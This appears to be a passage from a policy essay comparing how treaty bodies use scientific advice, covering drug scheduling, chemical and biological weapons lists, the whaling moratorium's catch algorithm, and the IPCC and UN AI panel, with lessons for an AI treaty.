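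Neither treaty has numerical screening values like those of the Stockholm Convention. The 1961 test is quick to apply to a new opioid because it relies on comparison. If laboratory work shows that a chemical acts on the body much as morphine does, the committee can recommend control before anyone knows how many deaths the chemical will cause.

The Commission has more freedom to depart from WHO's advice under the 1971 Convention than under the 1961 Convention. Under the 1961 Convention, it can accept or reject a recommendation but, according to the UN's official commentary, cannot substitute a measure of its own. It decides by a simple majority of those voting. Under the 1971 Convention, WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. It can choose a different schedule from the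 one WHO recommended, or none. Any decision needs 36 votes, two thirds of all its members.

Suppose WHO finds that a sedative is highly addictive and recommends strict controls. Under the 1971 Convention, the Commission must accept that finding, but it may still put the drug in a lighter schedule if it decides that strict controls would keep the drug out of rural hospitals.

In 2014 China asked for international control of ketamine, an anaesthetic that some people take for its hallucinogenic effects. WHO's committee had already advised against this, because surgeons in poor countries depend on ketamine and controls could make it hard to get. This advice was partly a medical judgment and partly a prediction about how customs officers and health ministries would behave, so it isn't obvious whether WHO's committee or the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs should have the last word. In March 2015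 the Commission postponed its decision and asked for more information. WHO's committee repeated its advice later that year.

A state that objects to a decision under either treaty can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council, another body of governments, to review it. Under the 1971 Convention, a state can also give notice within 180 days that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls, though it must still apply some. The 1961 Convention has no opt-out. More than 180 states have therefore agreed to accept changes made by a commission on which most of them have no seat at any given time.

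### Cannabis: 27 votes to 25

Governments drawing up the 1961 Convention put cannabis in Schedule I, the main list, and also in Schedule IV, for particularly harmful drugs with no substantial medical advantages to offset the harm. It stayed in Schedule IV beside heroin for 59 years, according to UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*. WHO's committee did not formally review the evidence until 2018.

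The committee concluded that cannabis was less harmful than the other drugs in Schedule IV, and that cannabis preparations showed promise for treating pain, epilepsy and the muscle spasms of multiple sclerosis. It therefore recommended removing cannabis from that schedule. It also recommended keeping cannabis in Schedule I, because so many people use it and the health problems are common. WHO sent these and several related recommendations to the UN in January 2019, and the Commission postponed its vote twice.

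On 2 December 2020 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs removed cannabis from Schedule IV by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. The roll call in the Commission's *Deletion of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV* (2020) shows India, Morocco, South Africa, the United States and most of the European members voting in favour. If one of the 27 had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the proposal would have failed. If cannabis had come under the 1971 Convention, 27 votes would have been nine short of the required two-thirds majority of members.

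Most of the other recommendations failed. The 1961 Convention covers the cannabis plant, while the other treaty covers THC, its main intoxicating ingredient (UN Office on Drugs and Crime, *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances*, 2020). WHO wanted to bring THC under the 1961 Convention too, which would mostly have simplified the system, but the Commission rejected this by 28 votes to 23. It also voted 43 to 6 against exempting preparations with no more than 0.2% THC that contain cannabidiol, a compound that does not intoxicate.

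The vote to remove cannabis from Schedule IV mattered more as a signal than as a change in the law. Global Initiative's *Cannabis re-classification confirmed in knife-edge vote* notes that cannabis remains in Schedule I, which allows only medical and scientific use. Schedule IV had also required governments to consider special measures, including a ban on everything except research, but each government could decide for itself whether it needed them.

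Two years of delay over such a small change suggests that a careful assessment has little influence when governments see a vote as taking sides on drug policy. The 25 governments that voted against the change did not have to show that WHO had misread the evidence. The result was still better for the scientists than the one for asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention, where far fewer than 25 governments have blocked a listing for almost twenty years.

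### A new opioid, and provisional control

The same two bodies moved much faster on isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid that can be stronger than fentanyl. Laboratories in Europe and North America began to find it in drug samples in 2019, and then in the blood of people who had died. WHO's committee recommended placing it in Schedule I in October 2020. The Commission agreed in April 2021, six months after the recommendation and roughly two years after the drug appeared on the market.

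There was much less evidence on isotonitazene than on cannabis. Nobody had run clinical trials, and nobody knew how many people used it. But the committee could compare it with known opioids, no hospital needed it, and no government wanted to defend it. Tightening a control was easier than loosening one, even though the treaty has the same voting rule for both.

The Commission usually adds drugs individually, so chemists could respond to a listing by changing part of the molecule. Isotonitazene belongs to a group called nitazenes, and the Commission listed nine more nitazenes between 2022 and 2025. WHO had to assess each one, which takes time even when the conclusion is fairly predictable.

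Both conventions provide for provisional control of a drug before its review is finished. Once a government or WHO has given notice of a drug, all parties must consider whether to control it at home in the meantime. Under the 1961 Convention, the Commission can also require every party to treat the drug provisionally as if it were in Schedule I. It has no such power under the 1971 Convention, so each state decides for itself. The United States, for example, temporarily controlled isotonitazene under its own law in August 2020, before WHO's committee had met.

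Provisional control under the 1961 Convention lasts until the Commission takes its final decision. In the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, a change made under emergency powers lapses after thirty days unless the Council confirms it. Under the Convention, a drug stays restricted while the scientists are still working, so delay helps whoever wants control. But a harmless or useful substance could remain restricted for months because a committee is busy. That seems tolerable for a drug with no medical use, and much less so for one like ketamine.

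According to WHO's *Expert Committee on Drug Dependence*, the Commission holds its main session each March. This limits how quickly it can use its emergency power unless it arranges a vote between sessions.

### What belongs on the chemical weapons lists

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, publishes the criteria for the treaty's three schedules in its *Annex on Chemicals*.

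| Schedule | Danger | Ordinary uses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, or it poses a high risk because it is very toxic, closely resembles a Schedule 1 chemical or goes into the last step of making one | Little or none | Sarin, a nerve agent |
| 2 | It poses a significant risk because of its toxicity or its importance in making a listed chemical | No production in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas |
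| 3 | Somebody has produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, or it poses a risk because of its toxicity or as an ingredient | Possible production in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, which factories use to make plastics |

States must take these criteria into account, but the annex does not specify how many a chemical has to meet. Like those in the drug conventions, the criteria cover legitimate uses as well as danger. States can also list a chemical before anyone has used it in an attack, since it can qualify for Schedule 1 if its structure is close to that of a listed chemical and it "can be expected to have" comparable properties.

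The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors check, but the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Leaving a chemical off the schedules therefore makes its use as a weapon harder to detect, but not legal. A compute threshold in an AI treaty would leave a more serious gap if it defined what was forbidden.

### The first change to the schedules

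On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok and blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Soviet scientists had reportedly developed the Novichok group of nerve agents during the Cold War, but none of them was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules at the time of the attack.

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes what happened next at the OPCW, where Kelle was working at the time. At a meeting on 4 April 2018, Guatemala asked whether the attack might require a change to the annex. Two weeks later, Italy asked for proposals with a scientific basis, and Russia suggested that the OPCW's staff draft a change. But only a member state can start the process, which Kelle says the governments making these calls did not fully appreciate. The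 United States, Canada and the Netherlands made the first formal proposal in October, and Russia submitted its own package of five changes six weeks later.

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council's recommendation to adopt or reject a proposal stands if no state party objects. A single objection sends the matter to the Conference of the States Parties, as happened with both rival proposals.

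| Step | Time allowed | Joint proposal | Russian package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days | Adopt, 14 January 2019 | Reject, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | 90 days | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Conference's decision | Next session | Adopted, 27 November 2019 | Adopted in modified form, 27 November 2019 |
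| Entry into force | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

Officials used almost all the time they were allowed at each stage, even though this listing was about as urgent as any is likely to be. Russia dissociated itself from the Council's decision in January without blocking it, then objected with only a few days left. Without that objection, the joint proposal would probably have taken effect around October 2019, so the objection delayed it by about eight months.

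Technical advice did have some influence. The Council voted against the Russian package largely because the OPCW's staff had concluded that one of its five parts did not meet the requirements for Schedule 1. Russia then revised its proposals and suggested merging them with the other proposal. The governments couldn't agree on a merged text, but the Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus.

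The no-objection rule gives a dissatisfied state less power than the Rotterdam Convention does. Russia could delay the joint proposal and force a debate, but the Conference could have outvoted it with a two-thirds majority. Russia therefore had a reason to bargain, and the other governments had a reason to include its revised proposals if they wanted to avoid a vote. The changes then bound every member, and the Director-General reminded states that they did not need to ratify them in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019).

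The new entries include whole families of chemicals, which drafters define by the groups of atoms that may occupy each position in a molecule. An entry that allowed 100 groups in each of three positions would cover a million chemicals. Listing families makes it harder for a chemist to evade the controls by slightly altering a molecule, as the makers of nitazenes have done under the drug conventions.

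In August 2020, about ten weeks after the changes to the schedules took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself on any schedule. Kelle points to the limits of working from lists and recommends that states consider reaffirming and clarifying the convention's general ban on toxic chemicals as weapons.

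### What the scientific advisers could not see

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered Novichoks in 2011 but found nothing it could verify. A 2008 book by Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, and some technical publications gave chemical structures, but these did not match one another. When the board searched again in 2018, it found almost no reliable data on toxicity, medical treatment, protective equipment or methods of detection. One of the few exceptions was a 2016 paper in which chemists at a laboratory that works with the OPCW made a tiny amount of a related compound and measured its chemical signature.

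Some governments almost certainly knew more. British scientists identified the Salisbury poison within about a week, which would have been difficult without reference data. In a 2009 diplomatic cable, later published by WikiLeaks, the US government told officials to avoid discussing Mirzayanov's book. There are decent reasons for such secrecy, since details of a nerve agent could help someone make it. But it meant the board was assessing a danger while the best evidence was probably classified.

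After Salisbury, the Director-General asked the board to advise on new nerve agents and asked member states for information about them, in the OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018). The board could not propose a change to the schedules itself, but its report of 3 July 2018 recommended considering whether to change them.

The OPCW's public summary of its Salisbury findings confirmed that the poison matched the one Britain had reported, but left out its name and structure, which went to member states in a classified report. This was enough for governments to judge the British claim. Chemical companies and customs officers also have to use the control list, however, so the amended schedules describe the chemicals openly. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) includes registry numbers for looking them up.

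The advisers were therefore most useful once an attack had produced samples that independent laboratories could test. The criteria would have allowed members to list the substances earlier because they resembled known nerve agents, but either a government would have had to disclose what it knew or members would have had to act on conflicting published structures. An AI treaty would face a similar difficulty with evidence that developers keep confidential.

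### Biological weapons: no lists and no scientific board

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no schedules. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes, so its wording doesn't need updating whenever someone engineers a new microbe. Governments still have to work out what new techniques make possible and whether their safeguards are adequate. They mostly do this at review conferences about five years apart, with a small support unit and no standing scientific body to advise them.

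In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its tasks include designing one mechanism for reviewing science and another for international cooperation and assistance. As of October 2026, neither exists. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, any state could take part in the planned scientific mechanism's large Review Group, while a smaller committee of experts would write the reports.

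Delegates made some progress at a session in Geneva in August 2026, which Richard Guthrie covered daily in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They agreed that the Review Group would report to the parties every year, that each review conference would receive a compilation of five years' work, and that temporary working groups would address particular topics. The experts would serve as individuals, as the OPCW's 25 advisers do.

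Several questions about the experts remain open. Delegates want them to declare conflicts of interest but have not settled what should happen to those who don't. The United States was the only delegation that would not join a compromise on how to ensure a fair geographical spread. The chair set aside the most difficult question, that of which matters would require consensus in the new bodies. If experts needed unanimity to report a finding, one of them could keep it out of the report. Speakers at a UNIDIR event held alongside the session recommended recording dissenting views in the final text, which would avoid this.

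By the end of August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. But the group works by consensus, and no state is committed to any paragraph until it accepts the whole report. The remaining 6.5% includes some of the hardest questions, several of which have little to do with scientific advice. For instance, importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to export biological materials, while exporting countries want to keep control of those decisions. Because many governments link the two proposed mechanisms, a dispute about trade or funding could block the scientific one.

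The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. The chair has suggested drafting some decisions so that the conference can put them into effect immediately, because the following conference isn't due until 2032. He also pointed out that researchers have used AI to design viruses not previously found in nature. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said he was optimistic about December but warned that the process could collapse without an agreement. Some delegates have begun asking privately whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. It has no provision on international cooperation, so delegates wouldn't have to balance a scientific mechanism against one for cooperation.

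## The whaling moratorium: a ban that was to be reviewed on scientific advice

Under the drug and chemical weapons treaties, governments mostly had to decide whether the evidence justified a new control. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whale hunting, has faced the question of whether the evidence justifies lifting one for more than thirty years. In 1982 its members voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, partly because scientists could not agree on how many whales hunters could safely take, and promised to review it on scientific advice. By 1993 the IWC's scientists had agreed unanimously on a method for setting safe catches, but the moratorium is still in force.

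### Paragraph 10(e)

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits, seasons and sanctuaries in the Schedule, an annex to its 1946 convention. Members can amend the Schedule by a three-quarters majority of those voting. The convention requires amendments to be "based on scientific findings", according to the handbook of the IWC's Scientific Committee. A government can opt out of an amendment by objecting within 90 days.

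The older catch rules, which still stand in the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2019), rely on the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a whale population can replace every year. If this yield is 1,000 whales, hunters may take 900 when the stock is at its most productive size. The limit falls to 450 if the stock is 5% smaller than that, and to zero if it is 10% smaller. Whale surveys are rarely accurate to within 10%, so scientists with slightly different estimates could defend very different limits.

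The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives this uncertainty as one reason for the 1982 decision. It also mentions "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling", a reason that does not appear in the text of the ban. Paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule sets commercial catch limits at zero for all stocks, from the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 season on the coast. The members promised to keep the provision under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, they would carry out a "comprehensive assessment" of its effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

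The 1990 deadline applied to the assessment, not the ban. If the members did nothing, the zero limits stayed, and just over a quarter of the votes could keep them in place. If the drafters had set the ban to expire in 1990, its supporters would have needed three quarters of the votes to renew it. In July 1990 the members mostly updated the dates in the catch tables for another season and left paragraph 10(e) alone, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Circular Communication to Commissioners and Contracting Governments* (1990).

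The ban also covered all stocks, whatever their condition. Ocean-going fleets already could not hunt blue, fin, humpback, right or gray whales, and the smaller minke whale was the only commercial target left in the Antarctic, as *The "Whale War" Between Japan and U.S* notes. The Schedule still classes the fin whales between East Greenland and Iceland as a stock that can sustain hunting, but sets their catch limit at zero.

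### A catch limit from two kinds of data

The Scientific Committee wanted a method that would work with the data it was actually likely to get. In 1991 it chose a procedure that one of its members, Justin Cooke, had proposed. The core of this Revised Management Procedure is the Catch Limit Algorithm, a fixed calculation that needs only the number of whales killed each year and survey estimates of the population, with their margins of error. Huseby and Aldrin (2006), in *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, give the steps and the usual settings:

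1. **Model the population.** Next year's population is this year's, minus the catch, plus growth of 1.4184 × μ × P × (1 − (P/P₀)²). P is the current population, P₀ the population before whaling and μ the productivity of the stock. Growth stops when the stock is back at its original size.
2. **Admit what nobody knows.** Productivity could be anything from 0 to 0.05. The stock could be at any level from 0 to 100% of its original size, a share called D. Surveys could miss nearly all the whales or overcount them by up to two thirds. The algorithm starts by treating every combination of these values as equally plausible.
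3. **Compare the combinations with the surveys.** Those that fit the data better get more weight. But the algorithm gives the surveys only a sixteenth of their normal statistical weight, which has the same effect as making their margins of error four times as wide. One lucky survey can't raise the limit much.
4. **Work out a catch for each combination.** If D is 0.54 or less, the catch is zero. Otherwise it is 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P.
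5. **Pick a cautious value.** The previous step produces a range of possible catches. The limit is the catch at the 41.02nd percentile of that range, a little below the middle.

With a productivity of 0.02, a stock of 50,000 whales at 80% of its original size would have a catch limit of 780. If the stock fell to 60%, or 37,500 whales, the limit would be 135.

For a real stock these values are uncertain, and more uncertainty usually means a lower limit. For example, two stocks might both probably be at about 70% of their original size. If good surveys of the first leave a 20% chance that it is below 54%, hunters get a quota. If poor surveys of the second leave a 45% chance, its limit is zero, because the cutoff is 41.02%.

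Without any surveys, every stock level from 0 to 100% remains equally plausible, so the chance that the stock is below the 54% line is 54%, and the catch limit is again zero. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to hunt, and a government can try to meet it by paying for better surveys.

### Testing the rule on simulated whales

The committee tested the algorithm on simulated whale populations, because a mistake in a test on real whales might take decades to notice. *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms* (Cooke 1999) explains that it makes sense to test a whole rule rather than a single quota, because the danger of one year's catch limit depends on how people will set the later ones. A quota that is too high does little harm if the next survey leads to a correction.

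In each trial, the computer creates a whale population but doesn't give the algorithm its true size or productivity. It then generates surveys with random errors, usually every five years. The algorithm sets a limit, the simulated whalers take all of it, and the computer works out how many whales are left. The original trials ran for 100 years. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, repeated a selection over 300 years, running most scenarios 100 times. Their scenarios included these:

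| What could be wrong | How the trial represents it |
|---|---|
| Survey method | Estimates are 50% too high, or 50% too low |
| Old catch records | Whalers reported only half of what they killed |
| Productivity | The maximum sustainable yield is only 1% of the population a year |
| Unexpected disasters | An event halves the population, on average every fifty years |
| Environment | The number of whales the sea can support doubles or halves over a century |
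| State of the stock | Only 5% of the original population is left at the start |
| Monitoring | Surveys take place every ten years |

This approach suits deep uncertainty because scientists who disagree about which scenario is closest to the truth can still agree on a rule that performs tolerably in all of them. This probably helped the committee reach a unanimous view.

The trials cannot determine how many whales there ought to be. In one test case, the usual settings target a median population of 60%, 66% or 72% of the original level after a century, and the choice between them is a value judgment. The choice matters less in the very long run. Aldrin and colleagues found that all three settings left the population at 73% to 76% after 300 years.

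*Whaling* (1994), from the US National Marine Fisheries Service, announced the results of an independent review that the agency had commissioned. The reviewers found the algorithm "robust and conservative" in the trials done by then, and thought the IWC could safely use it for a short period before a thorough review. They also wanted a wider range of trials. The agency's preliminary view was that the IWC could adopt the procedure in principle but should not calculate quotas until those trials were complete.

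### What happened after the scientists agreed

In 1992 the Commission accepted a draft of the procedure but kept the moratorium. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that only Norway voted against, because it wanted to end the ban immediately. At Kyoto in 1993 the Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the finished version, but the Commission declined to adopt it. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the committee, resigned. In his letter, quoted in The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he asked what a scientific committee was for if governments treated its unanimous advice on a matter of primary importance "with contempt". He acknowledged that adopting the procedure would not have committed anyone to ending the ban, since members still had to discuss humane killing and international observers.

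A year later the Commission did accept the procedure. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) declares the main scientific component of the scheme complete, but forbids its use until the Schedule also contains the rest of the scheme. The scheme had to include an effective inspection system and a way to keep total catches within the limits. The resolution also makes clear that it doesn't authorise any whaling.

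Talks on the package lasted twelve years. Governments disagreed about how many observers each ship needed, how to track vessels, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the chairman proposed a compromise that would have limited commercial whaling to national waters for about the first five years. In 2005 Japan proposed its own version, which would have lifted the moratorium. It needed 39 of the 52 votes cast but got 23, with five abstentions. In 2006 the working group declared an impasse.

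Meanwhile, the governments that most wanted to hunt found ways around the ban:

- **Norway** objected in time, so paragraph 10(e) has never bound it. In 1993 it allowed its whalers to catch 296 minke whales, 160 of them commercially and the rest for research. It has since used the IWC's algorithm to manage its hunt.
- **Iceland** left the IWC in 1992. It rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), to which 18 governments objected. It resumed hunting in June 2026 after a two-year break, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026), although its government was due to propose a ban that autumn.
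- **Japan** objected too, but withdrew its objection in stages by 1988. It went on killing whales under the convention's exemption for research, then left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The Fisheries Agency of Japan publishes catch limits that it calculates in line with the IWC's procedure, including one for fin whales in 2023.

The scientists' method is therefore in use, but without the international inspection the IWC wanted. Governments that leave the IWC or opt out of the moratorium also choose their own settings for the method. Japan uses the 60% target, the least cautious of the three.

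### Was the demand for evidence sincere?

*The IWC moratorium on commercial whaling was not a value judgment* argues from the wording of paragraph 10(e) and related documents that members intended a temporary measure to deal with scientific uncertainty, and that campaigners later misrepresented it as a permanent ban. On another view, governments that opposed whaling on moral grounds hid their reasons behind a request for better science. Some opponents openly raised moral objections that no survey of whale numbers could answer. Animal People's *NGOs ask IWC to boost whale-watching, not whaling* (1995) quotes a draft statement that commercial whaling "cannot now be justified" even if it could be shown to be sustainable. In October 2026 a British minister called commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*.

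Others reply that the Commission was entitled to consider more than its scientists' advice. Taylor, an independent environmental scientist, responded to Hammond's resignation in a letter, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, which asked whether adopting the procedure would not have been just as political as rejecting it. Taylor also complained that outsiders could hardly follow the procedure and that it treated each species separately. The UK government has argued that a resource doesn't have to be exploited just because it can be, and that the history of whaling justifies strict monitoring.

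The scientists' own simulations provide a strong case for monitoring. They allowed for false catch records in the past but assumed that future whalers would never exceed the limit. If whalers cheated, the simulations would no longer show that the limits were safe. By 1994 the Commission had learned that the Soviet Union had greatly under-reported its catches, including those of blue, humpback and right whales. Under the Schedule, the inspectors on a factory ship work for the government responsible for that ship, so it was reasonable to ask for outside observers.

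Hammond's complaint fits 1993 better than the years that followed. Once the Commission had accepted the procedure, its members argued mainly about enforcement, cost and animal welfare, and few claimed that the science was lacking. But some governments objected to any link between completing the Revised Management Scheme and lifting the moratorium. They wanted to be free to vote to keep the ban even after agreeing that every condition had been met. This is better evidence of a settled moral position than anything they said about whale numbers.

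A government may legitimately vote against whaling on moral grounds. But paragraph 10(e) mentions only scientific advice, and it requires members to "consider" other limits without specifying any result that would oblige them to adopt one. Pro-whaling governments could fairly feel misled, and their opponents could fairly answer that they had promised only a review. Drafters of a halt on AI development could avoid this dispute only by listing at the start any ethical or enforcement conditions for lifting it.

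The IWC does have one rule under which a scientific finding can extend permission to hunt. In 2018 it agreed to renew catch limits for indigenous subsistence whaling every six years from 2026, if the Scientific Committee advises that the limits will not harm the stock. The country concerned must also have followed the agreed timetable and must not be seeking a different limit or changing the hunt. Members could probably accept this rule because most already accepted the purpose of the hunt.

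At the International Whaling Commission's meeting in Hobart in October 2026, Grenada, which was not a co-sponsor, withdrew a resolution from Antigua and Barbuda that set out a path towards resuming commercial whaling (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). The moratorium remained unchanged, 36 years after the deadline for its review.

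## Scientific panels on climate and AI: assessment without power to decide

The whaling commission's scientists advised a body that could turn their findings into a catch limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has no such body above it. It assesses what researchers know about the climate, and governments decide what to do about it in separate negotiations. The United Nations borrowed part of this model in 2025 for a scientific panel on AI, and a smaller group of countries had already started an expert report on AI safety. Both AI efforts have published quickly, but no government has to act on their findings.

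### Approval line by line

The UN's weather and environment agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected bureau picks several hundred to write each major assessment from published studies. The unpaid authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments, and must address every comment.

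Delegates from the member governments then meet the lead authors, usually for about a week, and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors have to confirm that any new wording still matches the underlying chapters, so governments can soften or cut a finding but can't easily insert one that the science doesn't support. Governments accept the chapters themselves as a whole, without line-by-line approval.

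This procedure has drawbacks. The draft summary on cutting emissions included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, but delegates in Berlin removed them in 2014. The material stayed in the full report. The process is also slow. The sixth assessment took from 2015 to 2023. But a government that has agreed to a sentence finds it harder to dispute the science later.

### Confidence and likelihood

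IPCC authors use two scales for uncertainty. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. It depends on the evidence, which can be limited, medium or robust, and on how far the studies and experts agree. Likelihood is a probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
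| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC needs both a likelihood scale and a confidence scale because the same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. Someone who has tossed an ordinary coin a thousand times can have very high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%. For a badly bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% might still be the best guess, but confidence in it would be low. IPCC authors therefore normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is fairly high.

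The Stockholm Convention doesn't define "likely" harm, and the IPCC scale would settle one argument this leaves open. Two toxicologists who both put the probability of harm at 60% would have to agree that it isn't "likely". The scale wouldn't help them if they disagreed about the probability. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people tend to take "very likely" to mean well under 90% even with the scale in front of them, though printing the number beside the word helps.

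### A report to order

A treaty body can ask the IPCC for a particular report. In Paris in December 2015, governments agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, a goal that small island states had pushed for. Scientists had published relatively little comparing the two levels of warming, so the conference invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on the emission cuts needed to stay within that limit.

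In April 2016, the IPCC accepted an invitation to write a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Ninety-one authors from 40 countries cited more than 6,000 studies and answered about 42,000 comments, and governments approved the summary in South Korea in October 2018. *Global Warming of 1.5°C* estimated that human activity had already warmed the planet by about 1.0°C, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.2°C. It found with high confidence that warming would likely reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. It projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C.

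Two months later, at climate talks in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The talks worked by consensus, so these four governments could block the word "welcome", even though they and the IPCC's other members had approved the report's summary in October. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

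The Paris decision had specified a question and a deadline, which worked well, but not what the parties would do with the answer. The promise to review the whaling moratorium had the same gap. The report still had influence in other ways. After it came out, Britain asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target, and in 2019 it adopted a target of net-zero emissions by 2050. But the special report took nearly three years from request to delivery, and that was quick by the IPCC's standards.

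### The UN's panel on AI

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and can add briefs on particular themes. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others.

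More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, with no more than two from any country or employer. The General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 it had to vote on the appointments, which passed by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected to the "nontransparent" selection and said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine supported the Panel but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

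The American objection is odd in one respect, because the Panel is purely advisory and countries cede no authority to it. Despite the objection, the Panel has two American members, as well as two Chinese ones. The vote suggests that even an advisory body can look threatening to the government with jurisdiction over the most frontier AI developers.

The resolution has no rule on how the 40 members settle disagreements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text to get the Panel started. In the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest and on approving reports. The AI experts are freer because no government or UN office can review or approve their findings, but outsiders have less information about how the experts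 reached them.

The rules on conflicts of interest are also thin. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep doing so. The resolution does not require the declarations to be published or members with conflicts to stand aside. This matters because some members work in the industry, such as Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. Such people may know more about frontier systems than most academics, which is a good reason to appoint them and to publish their interests.

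### What the preliminary report leaves unclear

The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers topics ranging from crop forecasts to loss of control over AI agents, systems that act with little supervision. The Panel warns of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make decisions but might get it too late, and calls the problem serious but not insurmountable.

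The Panel does not use a scale like the IPCC's. It warns, for instance, that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A reader could take "may" to mean a 1% or a 50% chance, and a treaty body deciding whether to tighten a limit would need to know which.

The Panel is better at identifying what researchers don't know, and its report lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. It finds that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed for an attack with biological or chemical weapons, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. On jobs, it cites American data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data showing almost no effect.

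Disagreements within the Panel are much harder to find. A disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" should presumably read "unanimous". The report leaves out military AI because the resolution excludes it, but does not identify any finding that members dropped because they could not agree. They may have dropped none, but if they did drop one, a reader could not tell whether the subject was missing for lack of evidence or because the 40 members could not agree on a sentence about it. Readers of an IPCC summary can at least compare it with the chapters.

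Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the report for smoothing over disagreements to present a consensus. They want the Panel to define what counts as consensus, present competing views and state its confidence in calibrated language. They also note that the Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

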